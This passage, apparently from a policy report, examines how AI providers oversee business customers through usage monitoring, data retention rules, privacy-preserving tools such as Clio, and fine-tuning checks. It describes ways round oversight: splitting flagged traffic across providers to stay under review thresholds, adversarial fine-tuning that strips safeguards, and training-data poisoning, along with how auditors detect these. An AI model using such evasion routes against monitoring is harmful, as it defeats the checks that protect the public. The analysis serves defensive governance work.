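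Large numbers in reports on distillation should be read with similar care. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* announced in September 2026 that the company had stopped an operation dating back to early July. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that the operation involved more than 15,000 accounts, but a handful of operators could have controlled them all.

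A provider could publish how many business accounts it reviewed, warned and suspended, and how it first learned of each case, without naming customers. If outside complaints revealed most of the serious cases, for example, it would make sense to spend more on handling complaints and less on another classifier.

### A harmful product made of harmless requests

The rates in the calculation hold only if abuse leaves some trace in the traffic, and some harmful products leave hardly any. The operator of a fake dating app might ask a model for warm, patient replies to lonely people, and so might a genuine dating coach. The app is fraudulent because its victims are paying to keep talking to an attractive stranger who doesn't exist.

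One group in OpenAI's June report asked for comic strips about electricity prices, based on a real newspaper's reporting. Any annoyed householder could have written the text, but the operators posted it through fake accounts that posed as Americans. OpenAI could connect the requests to the posts partly because the operators also used ChatGPT to polish reports about their own work. A more careful group that sent only the comic requests through an API would have revealed much less.

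Anthropic alleges that two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, routed live conversations with their own customers through Claude and used the answers as training data, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. This would be even harder to detect because the questions would come from real people who wanted answers, so a reviewer could read every exchange in full and find nothing wrong.

Looking at many requests together helps the provider detect some of these products. An account that requests five thousand reviews of restaurants in 60 cities probably belongs to a company that sells fake reviews, while a single request for a cheerful review may come from a diner who dislikes writing. The provider could find such an account by counting topics, and it can do some of that counting without staff reading the conversations.

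Counting conversation topics doesn't help much with the AI teddy bear, since it would only show that many people enjoy talking to the bear. The provider has to combine the traffic with what it knows about the product.

### Customers who use several providers

A business can also split its work among providers so that none of them sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the finished videos. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work.

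A business can also stay under review thresholds by splitting a task across providers. Suppose that three providers each review any account with more than 100 flagged requests a week. A scam company could send 80 such requests a week to each, 240 in total, without triggering a review. It could also use one provider until it gets a warning, then move to the next and start with a clean record. Many honest businesses also use several providers, to get the cheapest model for each task or to have a backup during outages, so using several isn't suspicious in itself.

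Providers can partly solve this by exchanging information. Anthropic and OpenAI report sharing details of malicious operations with industry partners. Website addresses, stolen card numbers and phishing emails are fairly safe to share, because other providers can check them against their own records. It is riskier to share a conclusion that a customer is malicious. If one provider wrongly labelled a security firm as a hacker and the others copied the label, the firm could lose access to every major model at once.

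A gateway such as Vercel's can see a customer's requests to several companies' models. But a business that wants to hide its activity can avoid the gateway and open a separate account with each provider.

### Which controls work against whom

Ansari's September 2026 study lists 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use, including usage records, output filters, rate limits and the power to suspend a customer. It rates 15 of them as deployable now, meaning that at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. This rating doesn't mean that the technology catches most misuse, and the study relies heavily on companies' documentation, which shows what they offer but not how well it performs. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating.

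Ansari also judged whether each control would be adequate against different opponents. The results for end users and for deployers, meaning those who build on or run a model, look quite different:

| Opponent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | 13 of 20 adequate | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 adequate | 2 of 20 | None |

According to Ansari, this is because companies designed most of these controls to stop misbehaving users and assumed the business deploying the model would cooperate. Only two controls remain adequate against a moderately capable deployer, and both use cryptography. One would prove which model produced an answer and the other protects the record of an agent's actions from tampering, but neither would reveal that a toy gives children dangerous advice.

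The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for businesses that use a model through an API. Ansari's most capable deployer is a state that can run models on its own machines and switch off the controls. The supermarket can't do that with a model that runs only on the provider's computers. It could still lie about its product, invent safety identifiers or split its traffic, and a provider with a hostile customer should worry about those weaknesses.

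Controls with the same name also differ between companies. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Google lets customers choose how strict some of its filters are, and Anthropic enforces its own rules on its servers. For OpenAI, Ansari lists a free moderation service that the business has to call itself. A scam company would never call it, but OpenAI also runs the classifiers behind its warning sequence, and these work without the customer's cooperation. If a law required only "output filtering", a provider could comply by offering a filter that the customer can turn down, so the law would need to specify who controls the settings.

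## Supervising without reading everyone's content

Most of the monitoring described so far involves processing what customers and their users write. A hospital may send patients' records to a model, and a companion app sends its users' intimate conversations. Nearly all of these people have done nothing wrong, but if a provider stores their text to catch the few who have, an employee could misuse it, a thief could steal it, or a court could demand it.

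Even leaked account details can do some damage. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, and taken the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. The stolen data contained no prompts or answers, so the main danger was convincing phishing emails. A leak of the conversations would have been much worse.

This objection is strong, but it applies more to some kinds of monitoring than to others. A provider can do most routine supervision without any employee reading an innocent person's conversation. It can do much less if its software can't scan the text. It will also miss some of the most serious attacks unless somebody keeps the text for a few weeks.

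### When a court wants the logs

A court can override a provider's promise to delete text, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that it was deleting evidence. On 13 May a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased themselves. The order covered most consumer accounts, as well as API customers without zero data retention, so OpenAI had to keep the text of businesses that had nothing to do with the dispute.

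OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but the district judge upheld it in June. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate ruling, which the district judge upheld in January 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. That sample didn't include API traffic.

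*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that the court order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their text. No contract gives the same protection once the text is stored. Anthropic treats prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information. It promises to tell the customer about a court order, unless the law forbids it, and to help the customer narrow the order. That would give the supermarket a chance to object, though its shoppers might never hear about the order.

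### What providers keep now

The four largest sellers of model access have different rules, and each makes exceptions.

| Seller | Usual storage of API text | Who can avoid it | Terms for the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Customers it approves | It can withdraw the exemption from a particular customer |
| Anthropic | Deleted within 30 days | Customers it approves | 30 days' storage for everyone, with some exceptions |
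| Google (Gemini) | Only after a classifier finds something suspicious | Customers with a master agreement, by default | For Anthropic's strongest models, 30 days |
| Microsoft (OpenAI models) | Up to 30 days, under its 2025 rules | Customers it approves | For Anthropic's strongest models, Anthropic's rules |

Providers usually keep some data even under zero data retention. Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers, and if the classifiers flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and retains suspected matches for manual review. Microsoft's automated filters also kept running for customers who had turned off storage and human review.

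Some features don't qualify for zero data retention either. A hospital with an approved arrangement with Anthropic might upload a patient's file through the Files API, which keeps files until somebody deletes them or they expire. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such a request, so the hospital has to check every feature its developers use. OpenAI similarly excludes stored files, batches of requests and fine-tuning jobs from zero data retention.

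Anthropic's published rules for its ordinary models are slightly inconsistent. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API text within 30 days, but its developer documentation states that it doesn't retain conversation content by default. Both could be true if Anthropic usually deletes the text well before the deadline. According to the first page, Anthropic may keep classifier scores for up to seven years after it flags a chat.

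The two companies differ most over their strongest models. Every customer that wants Anthropic's Fable 5.2 must accept storage unless it qualifies for an exception. OpenAI imposes stricter terms on individual customers. After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and then store the text in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep only the exchanges that its classifiers flag and have staff read them.

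OpenAI's approach spares most honest customers, but it works only if OpenAI already suspects the guilty customer, and the notice gives that customer time to leave. Anthropic's approach can find a customer that nobody suspected, but it burdens all the others. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because storage would have exposed its private test questions. Anthropic admitted in a risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but still considered it essential.

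By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do so. These controls make casual browsing much less likely, though customers have to trust Anthropic to act on what the log shows.

### What each design would miss

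A provider can learn how its models are being used without storing everything. The main designs for doing this differ in who sees the text and in which kinds of misuse they miss.

| Design | Who sees what | For how long | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Provider sees volumes, times and payments | Often years | A harmful product with normal-looking traffic |
| Scanning without storage | Software reads each exchange | Text for seconds, scores for longer | Attacks split into harmless-looking requests |
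| Storing flagged items | Software reads everything, and reviewers can open flagged text | Up to two years at Anthropic | Anything the classifier misses the first time |
| Storing everything briefly | Software reads everything, and reviewers can open some of it | Usually 30 days | Slower attacks, and harm that leaves no trace in the text |
| Summaries of grouped conversations | Software reads the text, and analysts see descriptions of groups | Summaries can outlast the text | Rare misuse |
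| Logs held by the customer | Software reads the text, and the customer's staff investigate | About 30 days | A dishonest customer, if only the customer gets the alerts |
| Sealed hardware | Only an approved program reads the text | As programmed | Whatever the program doesn't look for |

Scanning without storage is the most attractive of these for ordinary products, because it can block a request for help making a nerve agent without keeping a record of it. It works poorly when the danger comes from a combination of requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they could be the early stages of a break-in.

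If a provider keeps only flagged items long term, most of the customers whose text it keeps longest will be honest, because most alerts are false when abuse is rare. A security researcher or a novelist who writes about poisoners could have years of work in the archive, while an ordinary user's text is deleted within a month. The provider could reduce this unfairness by deleting flagged text as soon as a reviewer clears it.

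### Clio and summaries of groups

Anthropic described a system called Clio in December 2024. It lets analysts see how people use a model without reading their conversations, and works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as "asks for help with a cover letter". Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
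3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as programming down to narrow tasks, and another check removes summaries that could still identify somebody. Analysts then browse what is left.

Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This figure measures how well Clio describes overall use, not the share of abusers it catches. In a test on real conversations, the share of material containing private information fell at each stage and was close to zero by the end. However, a model graded the material for privacy, and it could have missed the same details as the models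 that wrote the summaries.

Clio has nevertheless helped to find abuse. Anthropic used it to spot a network of accounts that sent similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Classifiers that judged conversations one at a time had missed the network because each request looked harmless. To act on such a finding, authorised staff have to trace the conversations back to the accounts, so privacy depends on rules about who may do this as well as on the software.

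Clio's minimum group size limits its use as a safety tool. If one employee of a biology start-up asks for help with a pathogen, no large group of similar requests will form, and Clio will leave the case out because including it could identify someone. Lowering the minimum would catch smaller operations but also expose more individuals. Clio is therefore far better suited to detecting fake reviews and spam than rare, catastrophic misuse.

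Anthropic first used Clio on its consumer chatbot. In September 2025 it applied similar methods to a million API transcripts and found that in 77% of them the user had handed a whole task to the model. OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT the same month in which classifiers sorted more than a million conversations and no researcher read the messages. Google researchers had proposed a stricter version of Clio, called Urania, in June 2025. It adds random noise to mathematically limit how much any one conversation can affect the published summaries. The noise also obscures small groups, which makes rare misuse even harder to see.

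### Leaving the logs with the customer

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to look for patterns over time without holding the customer's text. Both methods keep the conversations in storage that the customer controls, where automated systems read them. OpenAI also offers to store the text, encrypted with keys only the customer has.

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the system creates a "Safety Case" when it finds a threat. The case contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team uses it to decide which of its own logs to open. On Amazon's service and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves that company's environment.

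Anthropic designed this system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Many accepted that a person should check each alert but needed that person to be their own employee, because only certain staff may see privileged legal documents or inside information. The monitoring looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Customers pay their cloud company for the storage, but Anthropic doesn't charge for the monitoring.

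OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI also gets an alert, but sees only the category and severity of the suspected activity. The customer sees the full alert and can share the underlying text if it wants to appeal.

This difference matters a lot if the customer is the offender, because its own staff can ignore the alerts. If OpenAI also receives a series of severe cybersecurity alerts, it can ask the customer for an explanation and restrict access if the answer is poor. But OpenAI can't tell from a category and a severity level whether it has found a criminal or a penetration tester. It has to rely on the customer for evidence, and a dishonest customer will choose carefully what to share.

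Anthropic partly covers this gap by limiting its temporary exemption from storage to some customers' internal business applications. Giving up some visibility is safer with a bank's internal tool than with a companion app open to the public.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that promising employees can't see content is different from promising the provider's systems can't see it. Even when employees have no access, the provider's software still has to decrypt the text and read it. When the comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria it uses to label activity unsafe. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper that helps experts judge the design, but only an outside test can show whether the running system matches it.

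The meaning of "zero data retention" has also changed. Under the older arrangement, the provider deleted the text after the model answered. Under the newer arrangements, the provider still keeps nothing, but the customer has to hold a rolling store of conversations that it might otherwise have deleted. A hacker who breaks into the customer's cloud account could take them, and a court could order the customer to produce them. It's less clear whether someone suing the provider could obtain them. The provider would argue that it doesn't control the storage, while the other side could point out that the provider's software reads the files every day.

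### Processing in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware, usually called a trusted execution environment, could replace some of this trust with technical proof. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses, so even the company that owns the machine can't easily read it. Before sending any text, the customer's software gets a signed statement from the processor identifying exactly which program is running. If it isn't the program outside experts have inspected, the software doesn't send the text.

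Apple has used a related design since 2024 to run AI requests from its own devices. In 2025, Google announced a similar service and Anthropic published research on running models this way. For supervision, the sealed program would contain a classifier as well as the model, and release only the answer and perhaps an alert. A hospital could then verify that no employee of the provider could read its records, instead of having to trust the provider as it does today.

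Secure processors can still leak the data they are meant to protect. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from several current makes of secure processor. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so an untrustworthy data centre is a bigger worry than a remote hacker. Even if the processors were perfectly secure, the provider would struggle to improve its classifiers, because it couldn't see the content they had misjudged. Customers could share some wrongly flagged examples, but abusers are unlikely to share the ones the classifier missed.

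### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off services to an important customer without opening its files. The case mainly concerned cloud storage, but it is a good test of how far a supplier can enforce its rules using business records alone.

*The Guardian* and the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company opened a review with an outside law firm.

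Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the result on 25 September. The company had examined its own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, without accessing the customer's content. It found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including how much storage Israel's defence ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry and continued its other work for the ministry.

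These records could show that the ministry was storing a great deal of data in a particular place, but not whether the files were recordings, whose voices were in them, or whether officers had used them to choose targets for air strikes. Those claims rested on the journalists' sources. Microsoft had enough evidence to conclude that the customer was probably breaking its terms, which a supplier can reasonably treat as grounds for withdrawing a service, even though the evidence would not have been enough to prove a crime.

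The case is less encouraging as an example of detection, since it is much easier to confirm a specific allegation from metadata than to discover misuse that way. Microsoft had completed an earlier review in May and reported no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It acted on the surveillance only after journalists told it what to look for. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything.

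Microsoft's refusal to open the files protected its customer's privacy, but the people whose calls the unit had allegedly recorded were not Microsoft's customers and had no say. A privacy rule that never lets a supplier look at customers' files can therefore protect a customer who is violating the privacy of many others. Outside complaints and journalism are more important where the supplier can't look. Even so, listening to the calls would have been a further intrusion.

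### What data protection law allows

Under EU data protection law, the business customer is the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and the provider is usually its "processor", which handles the data on the customer's behalf. The supermarket decides to run a shopping assistant, so it must tell shoppers what happens to their questions and have a legal basis for using them. As processor, the provider must keep the questions secure and may process them only on the supermarket's documented instructions.

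Few customers would ask a provider to monitor them, so providers write the instruction into the contract. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) lists abuse, trust and safety monitoring among the purposes for which OpenAI processes a customer's data. By signing, the customer instructs OpenAI to do this monitoring. Without such a clause, a provider might be unable to check whether someone was using its service to commit fraud.

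A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Scanning the supermarket's traffic for phishing is fairly clearly within the contract, but keeping the conversations to study criminal methods, or passing them to another provider, probably isn't. The provider could argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing crime, but it would have to weigh that interest against the shoppers' rights. A general interest in safety wouldn't be enough for health data, which needs an additional justification.

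The law also limits how much data a company may hold and for how long. It sets no number of days, so a provider must be able to explain why it needs 30 days rather than 10. A reason that justifies 30 days for a model capable of serious cyberattacks may not justify it for one that drafts product descriptions. Hashing a user's name before sending it, as OpenAI advises for safety identifiers, reduces the risk but doesn't normally exempt the data from the law, because the business can still work out who the person is.

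American health privacy law allows more storage than many customers assume. Anthropic offers hospitals and similar organisations an arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs and doesn't require immediate deletion. OpenAI also lets some healthcare customers send patient data under its encrypted storage option. A hospital may still prefer zero data retention, but often because of its own policy or a promise to patients rather than because the law requires it.

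### Choosing a proportionate level

A provider should begin with the least revealing evidence and open text only when it has a reason. It can then store every conversation but read very few. As a made-up example, suppose the supermarket's assistant handles 200,000 conversations a day and the provider stores them for 30 days, for a total of 6 million. If software flags one in a thousand, that gives 6,000 conversations, most of them harmless. Grouping these by end user might leave 40 people with a worrying pattern. A reviewer who opened ten conversations from each would read 400, or one in every 15,000 stored.

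Under this gradual approach, a provider that waits for a pattern will sometimes act too late. The threshold for human review should therefore depend on how bad the harm could be. An apparent request for help with a biological weapon justifies opening the text at once, even if the alert is probably false, but a suspected fake restaurant review does not. Providers should publish the threshold in general terms, without the exact trigger, so that customers know what they are agreeing to.

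Providers face a similar choice over how long to store conversations. Cutting storage from 30 days to seven would leave only 1.4 million of the supermarket's conversations for a thief to steal, but the provider would never have a complete record of an attack that lasted ten days. Anthropic requires storage only for its most capable models, which is reasonable because a patient attacker could do the most damage with them. Providers could make a stronger case for 30 days by publishing how long the attacks they caught lasted.

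When a customer holds the logs, someone outside the customer's organization should also learn about serious alerts. OpenAI's category and severity signal does this while revealing very little. An honest customer may still dislike it, because a supplier that can end its access would have a record of any false alarm about its security research. A provider can limit that harm by asking for an explanation before it acts, except in emergencies, and by deleting alerts that the customer has explained.

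Some supervision needs no user content. Questioning the toymaker or testing the toy would reveal more about the AI teddy bear than reading a month of children's conversations with it. For products like this, where the danger comes from the design, providers should try other checks before reading users' text. Reading it is harder to avoid with internal tools, because the only evidence may be in the logs.

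## Supervising customers who fine-tune

A provider's safety test results may no longer hold once a customer has fine-tuned the model. Research since 2023 has found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. The customer may not notice, because the altered model can still do its job well. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) makes the same point about deliberate attacks, in which good performance on the stated task hides the loss of safety.

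*Surgery* (2026) argues that hosting fine-tuned models makes the provider fully responsible for their safety. That seems too strong, since the customer chooses the training examples and knows the product. But the provider runs the training and can refuse to release the resulting model, so it can do more to make these models safe than it can for most of what its customers build.

### Who can still fine-tune

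OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. These are business decisions rather than safety checks, but they leave OpenAI with customers whose past behaviour it can look up.

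Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, is keeping its fine-tuning service open longer than OpenAI. Google still offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models and Amazon offers it for Claude, according to the software company Tessl.

| Company | Models customers can tune | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Recently active customers, until January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini families | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
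| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Customers it approves |
| Microsoft | Four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-20b | Customers with a suitable account |
| Google | Gemini models | Business customers |
| Amazon | Claude models | Business customers |

None of the OpenAI models in the table belongs to the current GPT-6 generation. This limits the worst harm a badly tuned model could do.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a further check inside the customer's organisation. Ordinary users can train a model, but only someone with an owner's permissions can deploy it.

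### Screening the training file

The customer uploads a file of sample requests with the answers it wants. Before training starts, Microsoft's software checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds material above a severity threshold, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* explains that the failure message lists the categories and that customers can't change the thresholds.

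Fixed thresholds cause problems for customers who have a good reason to train on unpleasant material. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a fine-tuning job that failed because the training data contained violent examples, even though Microsoft had approved the organisation to modify its content filters. The approval covered only finished models, not training. Ayala couldn't delete the examples because they were essential to the classifier the organisation was building. A tool for recognising threats, for instance, needs examples of threats in its training data. A provider could let approved customers like this train on such material, then test the finished model more thoroughly.

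OpenAI's customers have complained of getting even less explanation. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer whose file OpenAI had rejected as unsafe insisted the file was clean and said OpenAI hadn't explained what triggers these rejections. Outsiders can't check the file, but an honest customer needs at least the category of the violation and a few line numbers to fix a mistake.

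Screening can also miss harm, because a set of examples can teach a model bad behaviour even if each looks harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight harmful training sets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one set where 1% of the examples were harmful, the tool flagged some of the ordinary examples and none of the harmful ones.

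### Limits on what the customer can change

The customer chooses the training examples and a few settings, while the provider controls everything else. Microsoft adjusts only a small part of the model, which makes training cheaper but doesn't guarantee that the safeguards still work afterward.

Researchers have proposed ways to protect a model's safeguards during fine-tuning. The defence in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* strengthens the model before any customer data arrives, so the provider doesn't need to see the data. *Antibody* (2026) also intervenes during training, to reduce the influence of harmful examples without making the model worse at the customer's task. These defences could suit customers with confidential files, but a provider would still have to test whether they worked.

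OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. Several small changes could add up to a large one, so the provider should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version. Both companies also save copies of the model from the last three rounds of a training job, and customers can use any of them. A safety test of the final copy doesn't show that the other two are safe.

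### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including self-harm, illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category, and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content as in the training file. If the model fails, Microsoft also blocks it and doesn't charge for the training.

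Microsoft's description of these tests names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Microsoft has since let customers fine-tune more models, so it's unclear whether the open-weight ones get the same tests.

Safety tests can give wrong results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a fine-tuned model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier model trained with the same data and settings had passed. The examples only taught the model to plan data analysis. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. When an apparently harmless job fails, the provider should check its test before it suspects the customer.

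### How well automated auditors work

A tuned model may pass a standard test and still behave badly in situations the test doesn't cover. Egler and colleagues built an automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that looked for clues in the training file and used them to decide what to ask the tuned model. It could also question the original model and compare the answers. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

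The researchers tested the auditor on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models, all based on OpenAI's GPT models. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits. The table shows how often the auditor caught the harmful models when the researchers set the threshold to allow a given rate of false positives.

| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
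|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The file, questions, and a test adapted to the file | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training file was the most useful single source, but the auditor did much better when it could use the file to design a test. The "all tools" setup also included summaries of the whole file and the ability to run code. Removing the ability to run code cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but hardly changed it at 5%. Such a large drop suggests the 1% result depends heavily on how a few harmless models happened to score.

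The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so 1% means a single false alarm. A real provider's customers would have far more varied data. Even if the rates held, a provider with 1,000 training jobs, five of them harmful, would catch about three harmful jobs and wrongly flag about ten harmless ones. An auditor like this can select jobs for human review, but it isn't accurate enough to make the final decision.

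Cost is a smaller obstacle. A basic audit with the file and questions cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. Egler and colleagues also had a second auditor review ten such audits and investigate further. This process caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false positives, while a single auditor with the same tools caught 5.6%. The extra step looks worth paying for at roughly $10 or a little more per job.

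*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the original and tuned models more directly. It measures how differently they rate possible next words in a fixed collection of texts, and uses the differences to infer what the training changed. It also cites an argument that models tuned for one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to detect. A real customer's harmful examples could be mixed with years of ordinary data, so detection may be harder in practice than research on narrowly tuned models suggests.

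A customer can also be the victim, if somebody has tampered with its training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits tuned models for this kind of poisoning. On a verse-writing task, the poisoned models scored almost the same for quality as models trained on clean versions of the same data, so a customer that checked only quality wouldn't have noticed the poisoning. A full audit took 2.7 hours on one AI processor. Each further model based on the same original took about 0.55 hours, because the auditor could reuse the original model's answers.

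### Monitoring and withdrawing a tuned model

The provider's usual classifiers are particularly useful once a tuned model is in service. They are separate from the model, so they can still block a dangerous answer if fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse. The provider can also compare later requests with the training file, just as it can compare them with the plan the customer gave at sign-up. Egler and colleagues left monitoring after release to future work, so their results don't show how many of the missed models it would catch.

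If a tuned model turns out to be unsafe, the provider can withdraw it without cutting off the customer's access to other models, but it has to find every copy. Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions of a tuned model to other accounts and use a tuned model as the starting point for another. It also removes a tuned model from service after 15 days without use, but the customer can put it back at any time. To withdraw a model properly, the provider has to block the model and its copies, and retest any models the customer built from it.

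Providers also withdraw tuned models for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer that trains a model just before the January training deadline will be able to use it for little more than a week. Under Microsoft's June schedule, tuned versions of these models run until October 2027. A customer that moves to a newer, untuned model gets the provider's original safeguards back, but it should test its product again because the model's answers will change.

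### A clinic's letters to patients

Suppose a clinic wants a model to draft letters to patients in its own style. It prepares 3,000 old letters, removes the names and applies to fine-tune GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, where it is already an eligible customer. Microsoft says it doesn't share customers' content with model providers, so OpenAI wouldn't receive the letters. These checks could apply:

| Check | Access to confidential text | What a failure should trigger |
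|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | None | The clinic uses an ordinary model |
| File screening | Software reads every letter | Clinic staff review the flagged letters |
| Standard safety test | None, though an answer could repeat a private detail | Microsoft blocks the new model and tells the clinic why |
| Automated audit (not part of Microsoft's published procedure) | Software reads some or all of the letters | A person checks the auditor's reasons |
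| Monitoring in use | Software reads new requests and answers | The clinic goes back to an earlier model during the investigation |

The clinic's file could easily fail the screening, because real letters mention overdoses, assaults and self-harm. If the clinic deleted all of those letters, the model would have no examples of the ones that need the most care. Clinic staff should instead check whether the flagged letters are appropriate, and Microsoft should have a way to accept those that are.

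An automated auditor might make a similar mistake. In the tests by Egler and colleagues, the auditor gave a harmless dataset about proteins and disease high risk scores because it misjudged it as containing false medical information. But withholding the letters from the auditor would make it much less effective, since it caught very little when it could only question the models.

A reasonable compromise would be to follow the design of Microsoft's existing checks, which run in a private workspace for each customer. Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether the customer can use the model. An auditor could run there too and send Microsoft a score and a category. The auditor's full explanation should stay with the clinic because it might quote a patient's letter.

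If the new model fails a safety test, the clinic should keep using its previous model, correct the examples and train again. If the clinic and Microsoft still disagree, Microsoft's staff may need to see a few letters, preferably ones the clinic has chosen and anonymised. A single failure is no evidence of bad intent because, as *Antibody* points out, customers can include harmful examples by accident. Repeated failures would be more suspicious if the file contained material unrelated to patients.

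The model could pass every safety test and still write letters that give the wrong dose, so a clinician would have to try it on invented patients and check the results. The clinic should also ask it about real patients from the training letters, to see whether it reveals anything about them.

### When the customer downloads the weights

If the clinic downloaded an open-weight model and tuned it on its own computers, the letters would never leave the building, but the developer couldn't inspect or withdraw the finished model. That may be a good trade for a clinic, but a scam company could avoid the developer's supervision in the same way.

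The developer's main remaining tool is the licence, and some licences impose few conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 forbids a list of uses, and businesses that pass on a tuned version must include the licence with it. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and require them to delete the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit what people use the model for.

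Even with a strict licence, a developer without logs would have to rely on complaints or press reports to learn of violations. These might expose a public app, but the developer would probably never hear about a private tool. Legal threats could stop an established company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous group could ignore them and keep its copy of the model.

Technical defences are also weaker against someone who has the model's weights, because that person controls the whole training process. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* assumes that an attacker controls only the uploaded examples.

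Customers can also tune an open-weight model on a cloud company's machines, as Microsoft allows. The cloud company can inspect the file and withdraw the tuned model from its own service, though the customer can still move elsewhere. As OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, some customers who still need a tuned model will probably switch to open weights. OpenAI would then have fewer tuned models to supervise, but some would run where nobody supervises them.

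## Warning, suspending and cutting off a customer

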